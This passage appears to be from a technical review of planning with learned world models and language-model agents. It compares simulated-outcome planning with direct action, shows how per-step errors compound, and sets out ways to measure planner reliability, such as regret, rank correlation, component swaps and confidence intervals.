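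Over full games, Qwen's own simulations helped about as much as the true outcomes, even though two thirds of the objects it expected to find weren't there. The reminder, which contains no predictions, gave two thirds of the same gain. Chen and Chen attribute these gains to the text bringing the relevant part of a game's long history to the point where the model has to choose. Each game result comes from a single run, and the gap between 90.3% and 88.8% is two games.

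### Planning compared with acting directly

Several of these studies also ran the same model without a planner. The table also includes *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents an exact simulator they could use whenever they liked.

| Model and setting | Acting directly | With simulated outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
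| GPT-4o, live websites (100 tasks) | 26% | 37% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ALFWorld | 74.6% | 90.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 77.6% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5, WebShop, up to two checks before buying | 51.0% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5, WebShop, whole episode simulated first | 51.0% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5, games and robot tasks, optional exact simulator | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-4o, games and robot tasks, optional exact simulator | 40% | 36% |

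Planning on predicted outcomes helps in some settings and has no effect or does harm in others. The two WebShop rows, taken from *From Word to World*, show that the result depends heavily on where the planner uses its predictions. Simulating a purchase before making it helped all seven models tested, mostly by a few points. Planning the whole episode in the simulator and then replaying it in the real shop did much worse than acting directly, because the simulator produced false search results. GPT-4o's replayed plans succeeded only 56% as often as its direct attempts, but almost as often when Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results.

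Accurate predictions aren't enough if the agent uses them badly. With the exact simulator, six of the nine models that Qian and colleagues tested did slightly worse on average, one was unchanged, and only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved. Some agents hardly used the simulator, while others kept simulating and replanning without making progress. Forcing agents to simulate before every action lowered results further. In Chen and Chen's experiment, by contrast, true outcomes raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points. The two studies used different tasks and models, but their procedures also differed. In Chen and Chen's, a program attached an outcome to every candidate and compared the scores, instead of leaving the model to decide what to simulate and when to stop.

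### Errors in carrying out a plan

A plan can fail even if every prediction was right, because the agent may carry it out incorrectly. Replaying a simulated plan action by action isolates prediction error, since a plan that works in the simulator but fails in the replay must have relied on a wrong prediction. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolates execution error by giving the model a correct plan and all the knowledge it needs.

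If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the task, then a task of $H$ steps succeeds with probability $p^H$. Setting this equal to a target success rate $s$ gives

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a success rate of one half, $H$ is about 69 steps when $p = 0.99$ and 693 when $p = 0.999$. This gain of 0.9 percentage points in single-step accuracy makes the longest feasible task ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, that the software tasks models completed half the time were doubling in length every seven months. Under the formula, each doubling requires roughly halving the error rate.

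One experiment tested whether $p$ stays constant by giving models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. On every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 fewer than half of its runs were still error-free.

The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of the models' earlier answers. With only correct answers in the record, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more mistakes the models made, and larger models were no less affected. Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't show this effect, possibly because they work out each turn without referring to their earlier answers.

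This effect matters for agents that can recover from mistakes. It doesn't shorten flawless runs, because it begins only after the first mistake, when the formula already counts the task as failed. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs 90% of them without using extra steps. Only 0.1% of steps then do lasting harm, so the half-success length is 693 steps instead of 69. If seeing its own mistakes makes the agent repair only half of them, the length drops to 138 steps.

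Chen and Chen's results show how far off the formula can be when an agent can easily recover from mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B picked the best action in 85.3% of single decisions without simulation, which would give a half-success length of about four steps. Yet it completed 81.3% of full games, which lasted 17 steps on average. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the single decisions used a fixed menu of actions. In ALFWorld, an impossible action wastes one step and other poor choices add about 1.5 steps, so the agent can carry on after a mistake. The formula suits tasks with irreversible steps much better.

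Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in one response with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate per step were constant, GPT-5's result would mean one mistake in about 9,750 steps. These counts date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all three, so they don't show the limits of current models.

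### Language models as judges of end states

When a language model also supplies the utility, its ratings should depend on the end state, not on how the program presents it. Chen and Chen cite earlier studies that found language-model judges are sensitive to the position and length of the answers they compare. A developer can check for order effects by showing the model each pair of end states in both orders, since a verdict that changes with the order isn't evidence of a preference.

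Length had little effect in Chen and Chen's planner, where adding neutral text of the same length as a simulation changed accuracy by at most 1.1 points. The style of the prediction mattered more. Compared with no text at all, accuracy fell by about 3 points for the two larger models and rose by 2.7 for the smallest when the models described what an action would change instead of writing out the environment's expected response. The models wrote these descriptions separately from the expected responses, so the content may have changed along with the wording.

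A model's ratings can also differ from its own choices. Gemma-4-31B completed 77.6% of ALFWorld games when it acted directly, but 70.9% when the program had it rate several of its own proposals and executed the highest-rated one. The same procedure raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 74.6% to 81.3%. Elicited utilities therefore don't reliably predict what a model will do when it acts directly, and neither method is always better.

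DeLLMa's preferences predict what people want better than chance, but far from exactly. Liu and colleagues compared its preferences between pairs of outcomes with their own, and the two agreed 70.4% of the time using GPT-4, 69.6% using Gemini 1.5 and 65.3% using Claude 3. The human annotators agreed with each other only 77.5% of the time, so some of the disagreement comes from pairs with no clear answer.

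Turning rankings into utilities can hide these inconsistencies. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function fits its preferences. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same utility, and the planner then chooses a plan as if the model were indifferent between them. DeLLMa shuffles the outcomes and ranks them in overlapping batches, so random inconsistencies partly cancel out. But a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer descriptions, would remain no matter how many rankings the program collected.

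## How the reliability of a planner is measured

Most papers on planners report a success rate, the share of test tasks that the planner completed. This rate depends on the world model, the score, the search, the distance to the goals and the number of steps the planner may take. Changing any one of these can move the success rate by tens of percentage points, even when the model's weights stay the same.

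### One set of weights, two published tests

Maes and colleagues report that LeWorldModel reaches about 87% of goals in TwoRoom. In August 2026, Singh published an independent reproduction that also tested the original team's released weights. The original paper's appendix and code repository specify different tests, so Singh ran both and some variants.

| Goal | Steps allowed | Goals reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
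| 25 frames ahead (repository) | 50 | 42 of 50 (84%) |
| 100 frames ahead | 50 | 6 of 50 (12%) |
| 100 frames ahead (appendix) | 150 | 7 of 50 (14%) |
| The recorded agent's own target | 150 | 4 of 50 (8%) |

The first and last rows use the same fifty episodes. The planner solved 39 of them only when given the nearby goal, and one only when given the recorded target. It had three times as many steps for the recorded target, so a shortage of steps doesn't explain the drop. The cause is probably distance, because the nearby goals averaged 46 units from the start and the recorded targets about 136, which is beyond the range where latent distance tracks true distance.

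Only the repository's test gives a result close to 87%. The appendix's test also selects unusual goals. No recording is longer than 101 frames, and recordings ended early when the agent reached its target. A goal 100 frames ahead therefore has to come from a recording that ran to the time limit, and the agent had reached its target in only 91 of those 6,056 recordings. These goals are still reachable, since a simple program that knew the true positions and the door's location reached all 220 that Singh gave it.

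### When the test is at fault

For three training runs, Singh measured success in a 32-pixel copy of TwoRoom, built to run quickly on a laptop. The copy looked like the real environment except for an inset border and a narrower, higher door. The planner did worse there than random actions. The encoder had been checked on frames from the real environment, not the copy, and it seemed fine because position was easy to decode from its latent states.

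The fault became obvious when Singh measured the distance in latent space between the test frames and the training data. The median distance from a test frame to the nearest training frame was 61, compared with 2.4 between neighbouring training frames. All the planning results from the copy were worthless. In the correct environment the distance is about 0.01, and the evaluation program now doesn't report a success rate if the distance exceeds 1.

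Another error gave a more believable result. With the actions at the wrong scale, the released weights scored 46%, and every automatic check passed. The failed runs revealed the error, because 22 of the 27 ended farther from the goal than they had started.

Even a carefully designed experiment can produce a result that holds for only one trained model. Before running the comparison of same-room and cross-wall goals described earlier, Singh published the design, the decision rule and the episode list. The first model's gap in favour of same-room goals was 39.1 points (p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁸). The gap fell to 12.7 points after the correction to the action scale, and to −6.4 points on a newly trained copy, with a 95% interval from −16.4 to 3.7. The new copy reached few goals of either kind, which could hide a real difference. The p-value made it very unlikely that the choice of episodes had produced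 the first gap, but it didn't measure how much the gap would vary between trained copies.

### Four measures and a worked example

To see which part of a planner is failing, researchers need to know what would have happened under the plans it rejected. In a simulator, they can execute several plans from the same state. For each plan, they record the cost the planner predicted, the cost computed the same way from the state the plan actually reached, and the number of steps still needed to reach the goal from there.

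| Plan | Predicted cost | Executed cost | Steps still needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| E | 8 | 10 | 15 |

*Rank correlation* measures how well two columns agree on the order of the plans. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order. If $d$ is the difference between a plan's two ranks and $n$ is the number of plans, then without ties

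$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The order is A, B, C, D, E by predicted cost and B, C, D, A, E by executed cost. The ranks differ by 3, 1, 1, 1 and 0, so $\rho = 1 - 72/120 = 0.4$.

*Regret within the fixed set* is the loss from choosing the plan with the best score instead of the best plan in the set. The planner chooses A, which leaves 12 steps, while B leaves 2, so the regret is 10 steps. Dividing this by 13, the range of the last column, gives 0.77, which is easier to compare between tasks.

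*Optimism* here means the executed cost minus the predicted cost. It averages 1.2 over all five plans but is 7 for plan A, so the planner has picked the plan whose cost it underestimates most.

The table also shows that the fault is in the predictions, since the score works on real end states. Executed cost has a rank correlation of 0.9 with the steps still needed, compared with 0.3 for predicted cost. Choosing by executed cost would select B, with zero regret.

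Two scores can have the same rank correlation but different regret. A score that ranks B first and the other four in reverse order has a correlation of 0 with the steps needed and a regret of 0. A score that ranks E first and the others in the right order also has a correlation of 0, but its regret is 13, the worst possible. Zhu and colleagues computed regret for the best-scoring of 300 plans and found that starting points with similar one-step prediction errors could have very different regret.

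Measuring *variation across restarts* requires running the same planner again with different random numbers. One simple measure is the share of tasks that one run solves and another doesn't. This share averages 32% for the three runs of H-JEPA's planner that Liu and colleagues compared on AntMaze. A success rate alone doesn't show whether a planner solves the same tasks every time or solves almost every task some of the time.

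### Replacing one part at a time

The most direct way to find a faulty part is to replace it, keep everything else fixed, and rerun the same tasks.

Replacing the model with the true simulator removes prediction error. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) did this for LeWorldModel under two scores. One was latent distance, and the other was the length of the shortest path to the goal through a network linking stored latent states to their nearest neighbours. The table gives success rates on 100 tasks per row.

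| Task and steps to goal | Latent distance: learned model | Latent distance: simulator | Path length: learned model | Path length: simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TwoRoom, 75 | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |
| Cube, 100 | 31% | 38% | 50% | 74% |
| Push-T, 50 | 43% | 58% | 61% | 84% |
| Push-T, 100 | 14% | 13% | 28% | 36% |

If a planner succeeds more often with the simulator, prediction errors were causing some of its failures under that score and search. This doesn't show that any learned model could do as well, because the simulator starts from the exact state, including details that a camera may miss. If the planner doesn't improve, the model's prediction errors may still be harmful, because a poor score can cause failures even when predictions are perfect. On Cube, perfect predictions added 7 points under latent distance and 24 under path length, so most of the harm from prediction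 errors didn't show up under latent distance, the poorer score.

Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, made the same replacement and drew a different conclusion. With latent distance as the score, using the simulator changed success from 87.7% to 85.5% on TwoRoom and from 66.2% to 76.8% on Cube. In 86 of the 87 failed TwoRoom episodes, none of the sampled plans they logged reached the goal, so they attributed the failures to the search. But a misleading score can steer CEM away from every good plan. When You and colleagues changed only the score and kept the usual search, they reached 100% on TwoRoom, while quadrupling the number of candidates under the old score added at most 3.2 points on any task. The score is therefore the more likely cause of the TwoRoom failures, although Gao and colleagues also reached 99.2% there by starting the search from recorded plans and adding a learned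 score for actions.

Replacing the *score* with a true distance, ideally the number of steps still needed, tests whether the model and search could have succeeded with better guidance. If success rises, they could have. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* showed this on TwoRoom with a learned step count. This doesn't show that a robot could compute the true distance outside a simulator. A disappointing result doesn't rule out a fault in the old score, because the replacement may have its own faults, as the learned step count did with LeWorldModel's released weights.

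The true distance can't be computed directly from a predicted latent state, so researchers have to either decode a position from it, which adds error, or also use the simulator. If the planner still fails with both the true distance and the simulator, the possible causes are the search, the planning horizon and the step limit.

Testing a fixed set of candidate plans makes the comparison independent of how the planner searches for plans. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) executed the same 300 plans from each of 64 starting states per task and scored both the predicted and the real end states, as in the worked example. For LeWorldModel on Reacher, the rank correlation between score and true error was 0.46 for predicted end states and 0.98 for real ones, so the predictions caused the poor ranking. On Push-T, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.63,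 which suggests problems with both the predictions and the score. On Cube, it stayed near zero even with real end states, so better predictions alone wouldn't have improved the ranking.

A model and score that rank a fixed set of plans well may still do poorly once a search starts changing the plans to improve their scores. Min and colleagues trained a version for Reacher whose predictions distinguished actions 8% better, but its success rate changed by −2.3 points, with an interval from −8.1 to 3.5. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) reports that one model had a higher rank correlation than another (0.88 against 0.84) but a success rate 7.8 points lower.

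Researchers can measure optimism during the search by executing the planner's current plan from the initial state after each round. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) does this for each of CEM's 30 rounds and finds that longer searches can end in plans that exploit the model. To examine a single bad decision, researchers can restore the simulator to the moment of that decision and execute the plans the planner was comparing, as *PhyLatent* (2026) does for three failures on Cube.

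### Testing a better search

Researchers can also keep the same model and score but try a different search with the same computing budget. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined planners such as DINO-WM's, whose model takes five actions at a time. Neighbouring actions in the Push-T training data are similar, but CEM draws all five independently, so they partly cancel out and the planner rarely tries a sustained push. The researchers' version draws one action per model step and repeats it five times.

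Changing the search reduced failures from 135 to 61 over 1,188 episodes with three world models. The original search was therefore responsible for at least 74 of the 135 failures, or 55%, though the lower limit is 38% after allowing for chance. The other 61 failures could still come from the model, the score or a weakness that both searches share. The choice of search also matters when comparing models. On the Wall task, DINO-WM failed 13 times. Switching to a newer model's predictor removed 2 of those failures, and changing the search removed 11.

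If researchers already know a good plan, they can check how the planner would score it. Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues (2026) did this in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models*, using a simulated arm that rearranges blocks. On a task that needs 14 skills, such as picking up or stacking a block, the model gave the best plan a score of 7 to 20, compared with about 300 for random plans (lower is better). Although the score separated a finished solution from random plans, the search usually failed on tasks this long. It builds plans one skill at a time and uses the same score to drop partial plans that are far from the goal, so it discards necessary moves that bring no immediate progress. Keeping eight times as many partial plans didn't help.

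### What a report should state

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the test and to judge how much of the result is luck:

- the exact weights, how many times the researchers trained the model, and how they prepared images and actions
- the score, which predicted step it applies to, and how many actions the planner executes before replanning
- the search method and the number of candidates and rounds
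- how the researchers chose the starts and goals, how far apart they are, the step limit and the definition of success
- the number of successes and failures, the result of random actions, and whether every goal is reachable
- the spread across planner restarts and, separately, across training runs

Small samples need a confidence interval. The Wilson interval suits success rates, including those near 0% or 100%. For an observed rate $p$ in $n$ episodes, its 95% limits are

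$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

If a planner succeeds in 42 of 50 test episodes, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its success rate is 71.5% to 91.7%. The same rate over 500 episodes narrows the interval to 80.5% to 87.0%. If it succeeds in all 50 episodes, the lower limit is 93%, so it could still fail in about one episode in 14.

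Comparing two planners on the same episodes is more informative than comparing the separate intervals for their success rates, because only the episodes where their results differ help show which is better. Singh's retrained model reached 47 of 50 nearby goals and the released model reached 42. The retrained model reached five goals that the released one missed, and missed none that the released one reached. If the two were equally good, all five differences would favour the same model with probability $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 0.0625$, so this lead of ten percentage points is weak evidence that the retrained model is better.

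None of these calculations covers the variation between training runs. In Zhu and colleagues' curvature experiments, the standard deviation across three runs ranged from below 1 point to above 6, depending on the task and the penalty weight.

### Real robots and open-ended tasks

Researchers can measure the optimism of each plan a real robot executes by comparing the predicted end state with the one the robot reaches. Regret and rank correlation are much harder to measure, because they require executing the rejected plans from the same starting state. Researchers can put a cup back roughly where it was, but they can't exactly restore its position, the state of the motors or the friction of the table.

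Simulators can test some real-world difficulties separately. Matoses Gimenez and colleagues replaced the true block positions with estimates from three simulated cameras. On tasks of up to six skills, their best planner lost 1 percentage point and another lost 6. But the perception network was trained on images from the same simulator, so the test doesn't cover unfamiliar lighting, worn parts or a camera knocked out of place. As with Singh's 32-pixel copy, differences that people hardly notice can put images far outside a model's training data.

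The choice of tasks also limits what a test can show. You et al. took their starting points and goals from recordings used to train the world model, as is common in these benchmarks. A confidence interval from such a test applies only to tasks drawn in the same way. An assistant that takes requests from the public has no fixed list of tasks to draw from, and often no agreed definition of success or of the true distance to the goal. Its developers can count failures among past requests, but an interval based on those requests doesn't cover new kinds of request.
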